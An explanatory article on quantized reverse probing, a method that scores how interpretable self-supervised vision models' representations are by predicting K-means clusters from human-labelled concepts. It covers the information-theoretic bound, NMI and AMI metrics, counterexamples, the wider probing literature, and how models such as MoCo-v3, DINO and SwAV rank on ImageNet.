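# Quantized reverse probing: scoring how interpretable self-supervised image representations are

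## What the reverse probing score measures and how it is computed

Quantized reverse probing scores how interpretable a vision model's internal descriptions of images are. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*. They wanted to know whether a model that has learned from photographs without human labels groups them in ways a person would recognise. The score is a single number that rises as human-labelled concepts better predict which group an image falls in. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, had put a similar question to human participants. The newer method needs no participants, so it extends easily to dozens of models and a thousand groups per model.

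### Representations, self-supervised models and probes

A vision model turns an image x into a vector of numbers, its representation f(x). The vector has 2,048 entries for the ResNet-50 networks that make up most of the study, and 768 for the larger ViT-Base networks. Images that the network treats as similar get vectors that lie close together. The entries have no labels, and images with nearby vectors may not be similar in any way a person would name.

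Self-supervised models learn such vectors from images alone. Laina and colleagues sort the ones they tested into four families. Contrastive methods, such as MoCo and SimCLR, make two altered copies of an image (cropped or recoloured, for instance) and train the network to give them similar vectors while pushing the vectors of other images away. Positive-only methods, such as BYOL, DINO and Barlow Twins, don't push other images away, so they need another way to prevent collapse, in which the network gives every image the same vector. Clustering-based methods, such as SwAV, SeLa and DeepCluster-v2, assign images to groups during training and train the network to predict the assignments. The oldest family uses handcrafted pretext tasks, which are puzzles whose answers can be derived from the data itself; Jigsaw, for example, trains a network to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order.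 Some methods combine families, such as PCL, which uses clustering with a contrastive objective, and PIRL, which adds a contrastive objective to the jigsaw task.

Researchers usually examine image representations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a human label from the frozen vector f(x). If the probe does well on images it has not seen, the representation contains the label in an accessible form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique's popularity to a run of studies of language and vision networks between about 2015 and 2019. Its premise, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), is that a network processing an input only transforms the information already there. Reverse probing also uses a simple classifier, but predicts a fact about the representation from human-labelled concepts. One reason for the reversal was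 to credit a model for combinations of concepts, such as "red apple".

### From mutual information to a computable score

Suppose that every image x has a concept vector y(x), a list of 0s and 1s that marks which labelled concepts are present. The obvious measure of how strongly f(x) and y(x) are related is their mutual information, I(f(x), y(x)), which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

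The mutual information I(f(x), y(x)) cannot measure interpretability on its own. By the data processing inequality, no computation on x can increase the information x carries about y, so I(f(x), y(x)) can never exceed I(x, y(x)). The raw pixels therefore get the top score, even though a grid of pixel values is not an interpretable representation. The measure has to reward a network for making information easy to read off as well as for preserving it, which requires a bottleneck.

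Laina and colleagues create the bottleneck by clustering the representation vectors with K-means. This algorithm places K centre points among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps. Quantization then replaces each vector with the number of its cluster, written c(x). This preserves how the representation groups images but discards differences between images in the same cluster. Quantization also removes the effect of the vectors' scale. If a probe predicted f(x) directly, its average error would depend on that scale, so a network could look ten times worse just because its numbers were ten times larger.

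Cluster numbers have an entropy, which ordinary representation vectors do not have in any simple sense. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable that takes each value with probability p, it is the sum of −p log p over all values, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between clusters and concepts is then a difference of two entropies:

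I(c, y) = H(c) − H(c | y)

The first term, H(c), is the uncertainty about an image's cluster before its concepts are known. Computing it only requires counting the images in each cluster. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the concepts are known. Counting doesn't work for this term because, with more than two thousand possible concepts, a given concept vector may occur only once in the dataset.

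The solution is to train a predictor, the reverse probe. It is linear: each concept present in the image adds to or subtracts from a tally for each cluster, and the tallies become a probability q(c | y) for every cluster. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log q over the clusters in which the images really fall, so it is small when the probe puts high probability on the right cluster. It can never be smaller, on average, than the true remaining uncertainty H(c | y). Replacing the second term by the cross-entropy therefore subtracts too much or just enough:

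I(c, y) ≥ H(c) − average of [−log q(c | y)]

The right-hand side is the estimate, and it is a lower bound on the information. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, credit the inequality to Barber and Agakov (2003). They show that the gap between the bound and the information equals the average divergence between the true probabilities and the predictor's, so it closes only when the two coincide. They also note that the bound is often hard to use in practice because the first term is often unknown for continuous, high-dimensional data. Using cluster numbers instead of vectors removes this problem.

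A low score can therefore mean either that the concepts have little to do with the clusters or that the two are related in a way that a weighted sum of concepts cannot express. The probes are deliberately linear, so that the score reflects only information that a simple rule can extract, but this makes the score relative to that kind of rule. Ordinary probes raise the same difficulty, and according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers still disagree on whether they should be as simple as possible, so that success reflects the representation, or as powerful as possible, so that they do not underestimate what it holds.

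### A worked example

Take a model whose representations fall into four clusters of equal size. Before anyone looks at the concepts, each cluster has probability 0.25, and the entropy is 2 bits. Now let the concepts single out the right cluster with probability 0.9, while the other three share the remaining 0.1 equally. The uncertainty left over is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(30) ≈ 0.14 + 0.49 = 0.63 bits

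so the concepts supply 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 bits, or 69% of the maximum.

This assumes that the probe's probabilities are exactly right. If an overconfident probe assigned 0.99 instead of 0.9 to the cluster it rated most likely, and was still right nine times in ten, its cross-entropy would be about 0.84 bits. The estimate would drop by 0.21 bits, to 1.16, although the relation between concepts and clusters had not changed. This difference is the gap that Poole and colleagues describe.

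### Why held-out images and a fixed K

The bound holds for the probe's true average loss. The loss on its training images can be much lower, because a probe with over two million weights can partly memorise them. Using this training loss would make the estimate too high, possibly above the quantity it is supposed to bound from below. Laina and colleagues therefore fit the probe on one part of the images and compute its cross-entropy on the rest. They also keep the probe linear partly to reduce the risk of overfitting.

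The score also depends on the number of clusters, K. Entropy can be at most log K, which is 2 bits for four clusters and about 10 bits for a thousand, so more clusters leave more to be explained. As K grows, c(x) retains more of f(x), and in the limit every image becomes its own cluster. Information cannot fall when a finer grouping merely splits the clusters of a coarser one. K-means does not produce nested groupings like this, but the measured information still rose steadily with K. Scores at different K are therefore not comparable, and the main experiments use K = 1,000 for every model. This value is partly a convention, since ImageNet, the image collection used, has a thousand categories, but the order of the models stayed mostly the same for larger values up to 3,000.

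### The concept vector and the expert models

ImageNet's training set contains about 1.28 million photographs, each assigned by humans to one of 1,000 categories. These are mostly objects and animals, and many are as specific as a breed of dog. A self-supervised model might instead group images by setting, material, or whether a person is present, which ImageNet categories wouldn't capture. Nobody knows in advance which concepts a model has learned, so the concept vector has to cover many kinds.

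Laina and colleagues used expert models to supply the extra concepts, because human labelling would have required well over a billion yes-or-no judgements. These experts are supervised networks already trained on other datasets to recognise particular things. The researchers ran each expert over ImageNet, converted its output to 0s and 1s, and combined the results with the ImageNet labels.

| Concept group | Dataset or source | Entries | How an image gets its label |
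|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | Human annotators | 1,000 | One category per image |
| Objects | Open Images | 600 | Faster R-CNN detector, confidence above 0.5 |
| Objects | MS COCO "things" | 91 | DeepLab-v2 segmenter |
| Scenes | Places-365 | 365 | Classifier, one scene per image |
| Scene attributes | SUN Attribute | 102 | Classifier, several attributes per image |
| Materials | MS COCO "stuff" | 91 | DeepLab-v2 segmenter |
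| Materials | MINC | 23 | Classifier, one material per image |
| Textures | Describable Textures | 47 | Classifier, one texture per image |
| Colour | Basic colours | 11 | Colour quantization |
| Text | Text-detection datasets | 1 | CRAFT detector, text present or absent |
| Sentiment | Images from Twitter | 3 | VGG-19 classifier: positive, neutral or negative |
| Photographic style | Eight descriptive phrases | 9 | CLIP, best-matching phrase or none |

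The counts add up to 2,343 entries, 1,343 of them from the experts. CLIP, in the last row, is an OpenAI model that scores how well a sentence fits an image. The phrases given to it included "macro photography" and "a painting".

Converting everything to 0s and 1s loses detail. A detector outputs a dog's location in the picture and a confidence score, but the concept vector keeps neither. The material classifier returns one material for a photograph that may show both wood and glass. Some labels will also be wrong. The texture expert was trained on close-up pictures of surfaces, which differ from typical ImageNet photographs, and the authors found the sentiment predictions "somewhat unreliable". For the COCO segmenter, they tried discarding weak or tiny detections but kept them all because that performed best.

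They argue that such noise is small compared with the noise in the relation between concepts and representations, but they report no measurement of it. Its effect on the score depends on the kind of error. Random mistakes make the concept labels less informative, which lowers the score by roughly the same amount for every model. Mistakes shared by the expert and the self-supervised network can raise the score. For example, if a scene expert and the network both respond to a blue background, the label "ocean" may predict a cluster very well even where the photographs show sky, and this would count as interpretability.

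Laina and colleagues also checked how much the expert labels overlap with ImageNet's. A linear model that predicted the ImageNet category from the expert concepts alone was right for 46.8% of images, and they conclude that the experts add complementary information. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it shows that ImageNet labels contain distinctions the experts miss, while the conclusion depends on the experts capturing distinctions that ImageNet labels miss. Direct support has to come from testing whether adding expert concepts to the ImageNet labels makes clusters easier to predict, which they also did.

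### The computing procedure

Each model stays frozen throughout. The procedure first extracts a representation of every ImageNet training image and standardizes the features to zero mean and unit standard deviation, so that a few features with large values don't dominate the distances. It then runs k-means for 100 steps from each of five different starts and uses the clusters from the best run.

The clustered images are split into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%), with each cluster represented in proportion. A fifth of the training set is used for validation. This split applies only to the probe. K-means runs on all the images, which is harmless because the clusters are what is being studied and the probe is what could overfit. The probe trains for up to 100 passes over the data. The procedure is repeated with five separate clusterings per model, and the reported results are the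 mean and spread.

One pass of probe training takes about two seconds on a single graphics processor, and the clustering takes under five minutes on four. The expert labels need to be computed only once for all the models.

### What the reported numbers are

Laina and colleagues report four figures for each model. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the probe's first choice is the right cluster, and mean average precision reflects how well the probe ranks the images belonging to each cluster. The other two are normalized mutual information (NMI) and adjusted mutual information (AMI), where 100 means perfect agreement.

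NMI divides the mutual information between two groupings by an average of their entropies, so that identical groupings score 100 and independent ones score 0. The type of average varies. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2009) uses the geometric mean, while scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score*, a common software implementation, defaults to the arithmetic mean.

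The paper describes the NMI calculation in two ways and does not explain how they relate. The main text introduces NMI as a normalized version of the information it has just bounded by cross-entropy. An appendix describes NMI and AMI as computed on the probe's predictions. This seems to mean that the probe predicts one cluster for each test image, and NMI compares these predictions with the K-means clusters.

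NMI and the cross-entropy estimate are partly related. A probe's guess depends only on the concepts, so by the data processing inequality it cannot carry more information about the clusters than the concepts do. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) gives a similar chain of bounds, in which cross-entropy bounds the information in a decoder's output and therefore the information in the decoder's input. But NMI is computed from the guesses alone and does not depend on the probe's probabilities. In the worked example, the overconfident probe makes the same guesses as the well-calibrated one, so its NMI stays at 69 while the cross-entropy estimate falls to 58% of the maximum.

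Normalization can create a gap in the same direction. If the concepts only narrow the four clusters down to a pair, they supply 1 bit of the available 2, or 50%. If the probe also always names the same member of each pair, its guesses have an entropy of only 1 bit, and dividing the 1 bit of mutual information by the arithmetic mean of 1 and 2 gives an NMI of 67. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, object to symmetric normalization because the divisor depends on the grouping under evaluation. They would divide by the entropy of the reference grouping alone, which gives 50% here.

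Chance is the other source of inflation. Vinh and colleagues compared random groupings with a fixed "true" one and found that average NMI rose with the number of random clusters, most visibly when there were few data points per cluster. Reverse probing has roughly 256,000 test images to spread over a table of a thousand guessed clusters by a thousand actual ones, about one image for every four cells, so some accidental agreement is likely. AMI subtracts the agreement expected from random groupings with the same cluster sizes:

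AMI = (information − expected information) / (maximum information − expected information)

With this correction, random guesses score about 0 on average, and perfect ones still score 100. For the best ResNet-50 model in the study, AMI is seven points below NMI. Fixing K makes the chance component more similar across models but not equal, because probes can differ in how many of the thousand clusters they ever predict. Jerdee and colleagues consider AMI's model of randomness unrealistic too, although in their tests AMI gave results fairly similar to those of their preferred measure.

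The code would show which average the authors used and its exact inputs, but their GitHub page, *Quantized Reverse Probing*, lists code, models and data as "coming soon".

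## How predicting clusters from concepts differs from standard probing

A standard evaluation trains a separate linear probe for each concept, such as "red", "striped" or "dog". Laina and colleagues see three problems with this. Each probe tests its concept in isolation. There is also no natural way to average the accuracies, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Guessing is right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no colour probe if half the images are red, but only 0.1% of the time on a probe for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Finally, single-concept probes may miss that a network responds to red apples if it doesn't respond to redness or to apples in general. Researchers could train a probe for each such combination, but the study's 2,343 concept entries form about 2.7 million pairs, and most combinations occur in too few images to test reliably.

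A reverse probe uses the whole concept vector at once, so it gives a single score without averaging over concepts, although large clusters still count for more than small ones. It is less useful for rare combinations of concepts. If K-means divides ImageNet's training images into a thousand clusters, each holds about 1,280 images on average. A combination that occurs in only a few dozen images is therefore unlikely to get its own cluster, and the score then doesn't reflect it.

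### Red squares and blue circles

Laina and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a toy dataset of coloured shapes, which a representation places in four tight clusters. Their drawing has no numbers, so the coordinates below were chosen to reproduce its arrangement. The last four columns come from a reverse probe with hand-picked weights. It adds 5 points to a cluster's score if the image has that cluster's colour and another 5 if it has that cluster's shape.

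| Images | Position | Tally for red squares | Tally for blue squares | Tally for red circles | Tally for blue circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares | (−1, 1) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Blue squares | (−1, −1) | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Red circles | (1, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Blue circles | (1, 1) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A forward probe for shape needs only the sign of the first coordinate, and it scores 100%. No straight line separates the colours, because the red images lie at two opposite corners and the blue images at the other two. The paper gives the colour probe's accuracy as 50%, which is chance. That figure depends on how the probe is trained, since a line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four clusters correctly. But probes usually minimise cross-entropy, and in this symmetrical layout the minimum lies at zero weights, where the probe gives every image a 50% chance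 of being red.

The reverse probe identifies every cluster, because the highest tally in each row is the correct one. To turn the tallies into probabilities, the probe raises e to the power of each and divides by the total. For a red square, the correct cluster gets

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁵ + e⁵ + e⁰) ≈ 0.987

and doubling the weights brings this above 0.9999. The method works because a conjunction such as "red and square" is a linear rule in concept space. "Red" alone leaves two clusters tied, as does "square" alone, but only one cluster gains points from both.

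On this basis, Laina and colleagues say that a model can discover "red square" without identifying "red" in isolation. They found a similar case in a real network, MoCo-v2, where two clusters both contained French horns and the presence of a person helped to tell them apart. A forward probe could also detect the combination in the toy example if it were trained on the label "red square", because one line can separate that corner from the rest. But someone would have to choose that combination in advance, which reverse probing doesn't require.

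### Where the argument fails

The following two counterexamples are not in the paper. In one, a representation puts red squares and blue circles in cluster A, and blue squares and red circles in cluster B. All four kinds of image are equally common. The concepts determine the cluster, so they carry 1 bit of information about it.

A linear reverse probe chooses A when a weighted sum is positive. Let b be the sum for a blue circle, r the change when the colour is red instead, and s the change when the shape is a square instead. To get every image right, the probe needs:

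- red square in A: b + r + s > 0
- blue circle in A: b > 0
- blue square in B: b + s < 0
- red circle in B: b + r < 0

Adding the two conditions for A gives 2b + r + s > 0, while adding the two for B gives 2b + r + s < 0, so no weights can satisfy both. As with the forward colour probe, cross-entropy is lowest when the probe gives each option 50%. The full bit of uncertainty remains, so the estimated information is 1 − 1 = 0.

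A linear reverse probe fails when a cluster occupies opposite corners of concept space, just as a linear forward probe fails when a concept occupies opposite corners of the representation. The estimate of zero can also depend on the number of clusters. If the representation keeps the red squares slightly apart from the blue circles, and likewise the two kinds in B, K-means with four clusters could separate all four kinds, and the estimate would rise from 0 to 2 bits with no change to the network. That would weaken the argument that zero is reasonable because "red squares and blue circles" is hardly a natural category.

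In the other counterexample, the representation encodes a concept faintly. Suppose that images with a person in them have the vectors (10.1, 9.9) or (−9.9, −10.1), and images without one have (9.9, 10.1) or (−10.1, −9.9), all equally common. A person is present whenever the first number is larger than the second, so a forward probe scores 100%. K-means with two clusters separates the vectors near (10, 10) from those near (−10, −10), and half the images in each cluster contain a person. Knowing whether an image contains a person therefore doesn't help predict its cluster, so the reverse score for "person" is zero.

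The procedure standardizes the features before clustering, but this makes no difference here because both entries have the same mean and spread. Standardizing would help if a single entry with a small spread carried the concept, but that entry would still supply only about 0.05% of the total variance in a vector of 2,048 standardized entries. More clusters could eventually separate the people, but K-means tends to split the data along larger differences first.

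Forward and reverse probes therefore measure different things, even though their results correlate strongly across real models. A forward probe measures whether a concept can be read out of the representation, however small its share of the variation, while a reverse probe measures whether the labelled concepts organise the main groupings. Barez and colleagues list auditing for encoded sensitive information as an appropriate use of forward probes. A low reverse score would not rule out such information, because it could lie in a direction that the K-means clusters don't reflect.

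### Total information and usable information

Mutual information between the concepts and the representation is symmetric, so any difference between forward and reverse probing must come from the clustering or from the limits on the probe. Researchers had debated those limits for several years before reverse probing appeared, mostly in work on language models.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They found that a linear probe's error on ImageNet categories fell from 99% at the input of a ResNet-50 to 31% at its last block. Since processing cannot add information, they concluded that networks turn the information into a form that is convenient to compute with. As an illustration, they showed a photograph of a lion beside hexadecimal code for the picture. Although the code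 contains more information, a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. They fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones, and write H_V for the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach. The usable information from X to Y is the improvement that comes from seeing X:

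I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, then unlike mutual information, usable information can be created by processing, as when someone decrypts a message, and the amount X provides about Y can differ from the amount Y provides about X. A one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, is an extreme case of this asymmetry.

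A linear forward probe estimates how much linearly usable information the representation carries about one concept, while the reverse probe estimates how much all the concepts together carry about the clusters. In the four-cluster example, the forward values are 1 bit for shape and 0 for colour, and the reverse value is 2 bits. The mutual information is 2 bits in either direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) applies the same framework to comparisons between networks, and shows that two representations can appear different when compared using a restricted family of predictors but identical when compared using a more expressive one.

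Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view of probe complexity. They argued that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe they can train, since it gives the tightest bound. But they also pointed out that if a network gives every sentence a different representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then measure a property of the language rather than of the network. Consistent with this, vectors from BERT, a language model, yielded more information about parts of speech than fastText vectors, which ignore context, in only five of the eleven languages they tested. They concluded that the field should pursue "ease of extraction" rather than the amount of information.

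This objection applies differently to reverse probing, because clustering discards information. Two networks may each give every image a unique vector and still group the images differently, so even a perfect reverse probe could produce different scores for them. A more powerful reverse probe would also recover the missing bit in the counterexample with mixed clusters, but it would raise the scores of clusters that only a complicated rule can describe. Choosing a linear probe is therefore partly a decision about how simple a description must be to count as interpretable.

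Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, score a representation and a probe together instead of fixing the probe. Their score is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that the pair assigns to the observed labels, averaged over the weights the probe might have had before training. It penalizes probes that are too simple to fit the labels and probes so flexible that they could have fitted many other labels equally well. Across 28 language tasks, random representations never beat trained ones on this measure, and the best probe for BERT was sometimes nonlinear. They therefore reject the common assumption that a linear probe measures ease of extraction. Their point also applies to reverse probes, where a simple nonlinear rule may describe a cluster better than a linear rule with thousands of weights.

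### Controls and causal claims

A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe can only memorise. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one "selectivity". On vectors from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorisation is a legitimate part of knowing a language, and that learning the task and finding it in the representation are equivalent in information theory.

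A reverse probe's only inputs are the concept labels, so it cannot work out a concept that is not accessible in the network's representation. It can still have excess capacity if the concept list is long. With 2,343 entries, a probe might predict a cluster by adding up hundreds of weak clues, none of which would help a person describe it. Adding concepts can never reduce the linearly usable information, because the probe can give them zero weight. A longer list can therefore raise the score without making any cluster easier to name.

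Untrained networks would be a useful control for both standard and reverse probing. Alain and Bengio found that random layers alone could reduce a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so some of what a probe measures may not come from training the network. Laina and colleagues' main comparison includes supervised networks as a reference point but no untrained ones.

Researchers still use Hewitt and Liang's approach, designing controls for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines internal states taken from different positions in a language model's reasoning. Because position alone predicts part of the outcome, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text beat this control. A similar test for reverse probing would shuffle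 the cluster numbers among images of the same ImageNet category and check how much the expert concepts still appear to explain.

No control of this kind shows that a network uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method, and cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the network's task. The survey by Barez and colleagues reflects the view among researchers in late 2026 that high probe accuracy means a property is decodable and is most useful as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. One such test, amnesic probing, removes the direction a probe has found and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

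The worry also applies to reverse probing, and is somewhat worse there, because K-means creates the clusters after the network has produced its vectors, while a forward probe reads the vectors themselves. Even a perfect reverse score doesn't show whether anything the network does depends on those clusters.

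## How the score ranked self-supervised models and which concepts explained their clusters

Laina and colleagues ran the procedure on ImageNet, clustering each model's representations five times into 1,000 clusters. Most of the self-supervised models came out between 2019 and 2021, and nearly all were ResNet-50 networks. The table shows a selection of the models. An epoch is one pass over the training images, and top-1 is the reverse probe's accuracy on held-out images.

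| Network | Model | Training method | Epochs | Linear accuracy | NMI | AMI | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v1 | Contrastive | 200 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 44.4 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-50 | PCL-v2 | Clustering and contrastive | 200 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 62.1 | 53.7 |
| ResNet-50 | OBoW | Bag of visual words | 200 | 73.8 | 71.5 | 64.1 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SeLa-v2 | Clustering | 400 | 71.8 | 70.0 | 63.4 | 58.5 |
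| ResNet-50 | DeepCluster-v2 | Clustering | 400 | 74.3 | 70.9 | 64.0 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | Positive-only | 800 | 75.3 | 68.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | Clustering | 800 | 75.3 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 | Contrastive | 1,000 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 59.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | Human labels | – | – | 83.2 | 78.8 | 76.2 |
| ViT-Base | MoCo-v3 | Contrastive | 300 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
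| ViT-Base | DINO | Positive-only | 800 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 73.0 |
| ViT-Base | Supervised | Human labels | – | – | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.0 |

### The order of the models

Models with higher linear accuracy generally had more interpretable clusters. Across the ResNet-50 models, the correlation between linear accuracy and NMI, calculated from the published scores, is above 0.9. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between older and newer models. Among models with at least 73% linear accuracy, the correlation is about −0.2.

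The models rank differently by NMI than by linear accuracy. For example, DINO and SwAV share the highest linear accuracy of any ResNet-50 in the study, but their NMI is slightly below that of PCL-v2, whose linear accuracy is almost eight points lower.

Laina and colleagues write that MoCo-v3 is the best ResNet-50 model on three of their four metrics. It does have the highest published AMI and top-1 accuracy. Its NMI (71.45) is level with that of OBoW (71.50), since each figure varies by about 0.06 between clusterings. OBoW trains a network to predict which "visual words", or recurring local patterns, appear in an image. SeLa-v2 has the highest mean average precision, at 68.3, compared with 65.0 for MoCo-v3.

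The linear accuracies are not strictly comparable, because Laina and colleagues took each one from the model's own source, and evaluation code differs between sources. *PASS* (2021), which proposed a replacement for ImageNet as training data, measured how much the code changes the results. SwAV scored 72.7% with its own developers' code and 69.2% with MoCo-v2's, while MoCo-v2 scored 67.7% with its own code and 58.2% with SwAV's. The best ResNet-50 models in the reverse probing study differ by only a point or two in linear accuracy, so part of the difference between their linear and reverse probing rankings may come from inconsistent linear evaluations.

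### Clustering, training length and architecture

Laina and colleagues conclude that models trained with some form of clustering generally have more interpretable representations than others with similar linear accuracy. The clearest case is PCL-v2, which has an NMI of 68.9, compared with 65.3 for MoCHi, a contrastive method with the same linear accuracy of 67.6%. Among the older models, SeLa-v1 has an NMI of 59.9 and MoCo-v1 has 55.9, though their linear accuracies differ by less than a point. But SwAV also uses clustering and scores no better than DINO, which does not.

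These comparisons match models on accuracy but not on how they were trained. According to *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), SeLa-v2 is a re-implementation of SeLa with stronger image alterations and other improvements. Its NMI is ten points above SeLa-v1's, although both versions rely on clustering. For a better-controlled comparison, *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020), which introduced SwAV, trained DeepCluster-v2 in SwAV's best setting, for 800 epochs with eight crops of each image. The two models' linear accuracies were 75.2% and 75.3%. Their NMIs in the reverse probing study are 69.4 and 68.8, so the two clustering methods differ by about half a point when trained with the same recipe.

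Longer training raised NMI for some methods but not others. Between 200 and 800 epochs, MoCo-v2's NMI rose from 64.8 to 69.0, MoCHi's rose from 65.3 to 69.0, and SimCLR's rose by about two points. DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV got better at ImageNet classification with longer training, but their clusters did not become easier to describe. DeepCluster-v2's linear accuracy rose by almost a point between 400 and 800 epochs while its NMI fell from 70.9 to 69.4, and SwAV's NMI fell slightly between 200 and 800 epochs.

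The largest differences come from the type of network. Switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-Base, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, raised DINO's linear accuracy by 2.9 points and its NMI by 12.7. For MoCo-v3, the gains were 2.1 and 7.6. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations* (2022) also found that DINO features cluster well. When it grouped images from 200 ImageNet categories, the groups matched the true categories for 83.1% of images with DINO and 59.2% with SwAV.

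The comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture. ViT-Base is the larger network, but its vectors are shorter, which may suit K-means. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020) found in *Self-Supervised Learning for Large-Scale Unsupervised Image Clustering* that networks with very long vectors clustered worse than their linear accuracy would suggest. They tested two published SimCLRv2 networks, one three times as wide as the other. The wider one had higher linear accuracy, 79.8% against 77.2%, but its clusters identified the right ImageNet category for only 31.2% of images, against 39.1% for the narrower one. They did not determine whether the clustering method or the features caused this. The transformer versions of DINO and MoCo-v3 are also hard to compare, because DINO trained for more than twice as long.

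### Whether K-means favours models trained by clustering

A model that learns by clustering may produce compact groups that K-means finds easily, so its high score could reflect a match between training and evaluation. This objection applies especially to DeepCluster-v2, because its training compares image features directly with cluster centres.

Laina and colleagues reply that the clustering algorithms differ from theirs. DeepCluster-v2 uses a spherical version of K-means, and SeLa assigns images by a different procedure. Both train with 3,000 groups, and there is no reason to expect their representations to be ideal for every K. They also note that the two top-ranked models are MoCo-v3, which is contrastive, and OBoW, which they describe as taking a different approach from earlier methods.

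OBoW is weak evidence that the evaluation is neutral, because elsewhere the paper lists it among the methods that use clustering and rank well. It cannot support both the advantage of clustering and the neutrality of the evaluation. MoCo-v3 shows that a model can score well without clustering, but the evaluation could still have a smaller bias that lifts clustering-based models by a point or two.

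They also cite Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, whose results support them more firmly. That study ran K-means on ImageNet features and compared the clusters with ImageNet's categories without using a probe. SwAV's clusters matched the right category for only 15.0% of images, against 23.1% for MoCo-v2 and 33.2% for InfoMin, another contrastive method. SwAV is trained by clustering, so such training evidently does not guarantee good K-means clusters. In the reverse probing study, however, SwAV and InfoMin are nearly equal, with NMIs of 68.8 and 69.2. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions before clustering, while Laina and colleagues standardized the features, so how well a model clusters may depend on how the features are prepared as well as on the network.

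A further test used the groups to which a model had itself assigned the images. SeLa, introduced in *Self-labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019), alternates between training the network to predict each image's current label and reassigning the labels to fit the network's predictions. Without a constraint, every image would end up in one group, which is trivial to predict, so SeLa requires all groups to be the same size. K-means has no such rule, so its clusters can follow uneven groupings in the data.

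Laina and colleagues trained reverse probes on SeLa-v1's own 3,000 labels and on 3,000 K-means clusters of the same model's vectors. The K-means clusters were easier to describe, with an NMI of 64.7 compared with 62.0 for SeLa-v1's labels. SCAN starts from MoCo features and learns its own grouping, and its 1,000 groups were easier to describe than K-means clusters, with an NMI of 73.8 compared with 69.0. SCAN's score is higher than that of any self-supervised ResNet-50 in the main ranking, so K-means can miss an interpretable grouping that the same features support.

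The test shows that the choice of grouping can change a score by several points, more than most of the differences between recent models. It does not establish whether K-means favors one family of models over another. Repeating the whole ranking with a different clustering algorithm would test that directly, but Laina and colleagues varied only the number of clusters.

### Other cluster counts and other images

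As K rose from 1,000 to 3,000, MoCo-v3, OBoW and DeepCluster-v2 kept the highest scores, and the gaps between them narrowed. BYOL caught up with them at higher K, while PCL-v2 fell behind, which makes PCL-v2 a weaker example of the advantage of clustering-based methods.

Laina and colleagues tested whether the ranking depended on ImageNet photographs by applying four of the models, without retraining them, to Places-365, a collection of scene photographs. They computed new clusters, trained new probes, and used Places-365's human scene labels in place of ImageNet's labels. With 1,000 clusters, DeepCluster-v2 had an NMI of 58.3, SwAV 58.0, SeLa-v2 56.7 and MoCo-v2 54.8. DeepCluster-v2 had also led these four on ImageNet, but SeLa-v2 had ranked above SwAV there. The test did not include MoCo-v3 or OBoW, the top two models in the ImageNet ranking.

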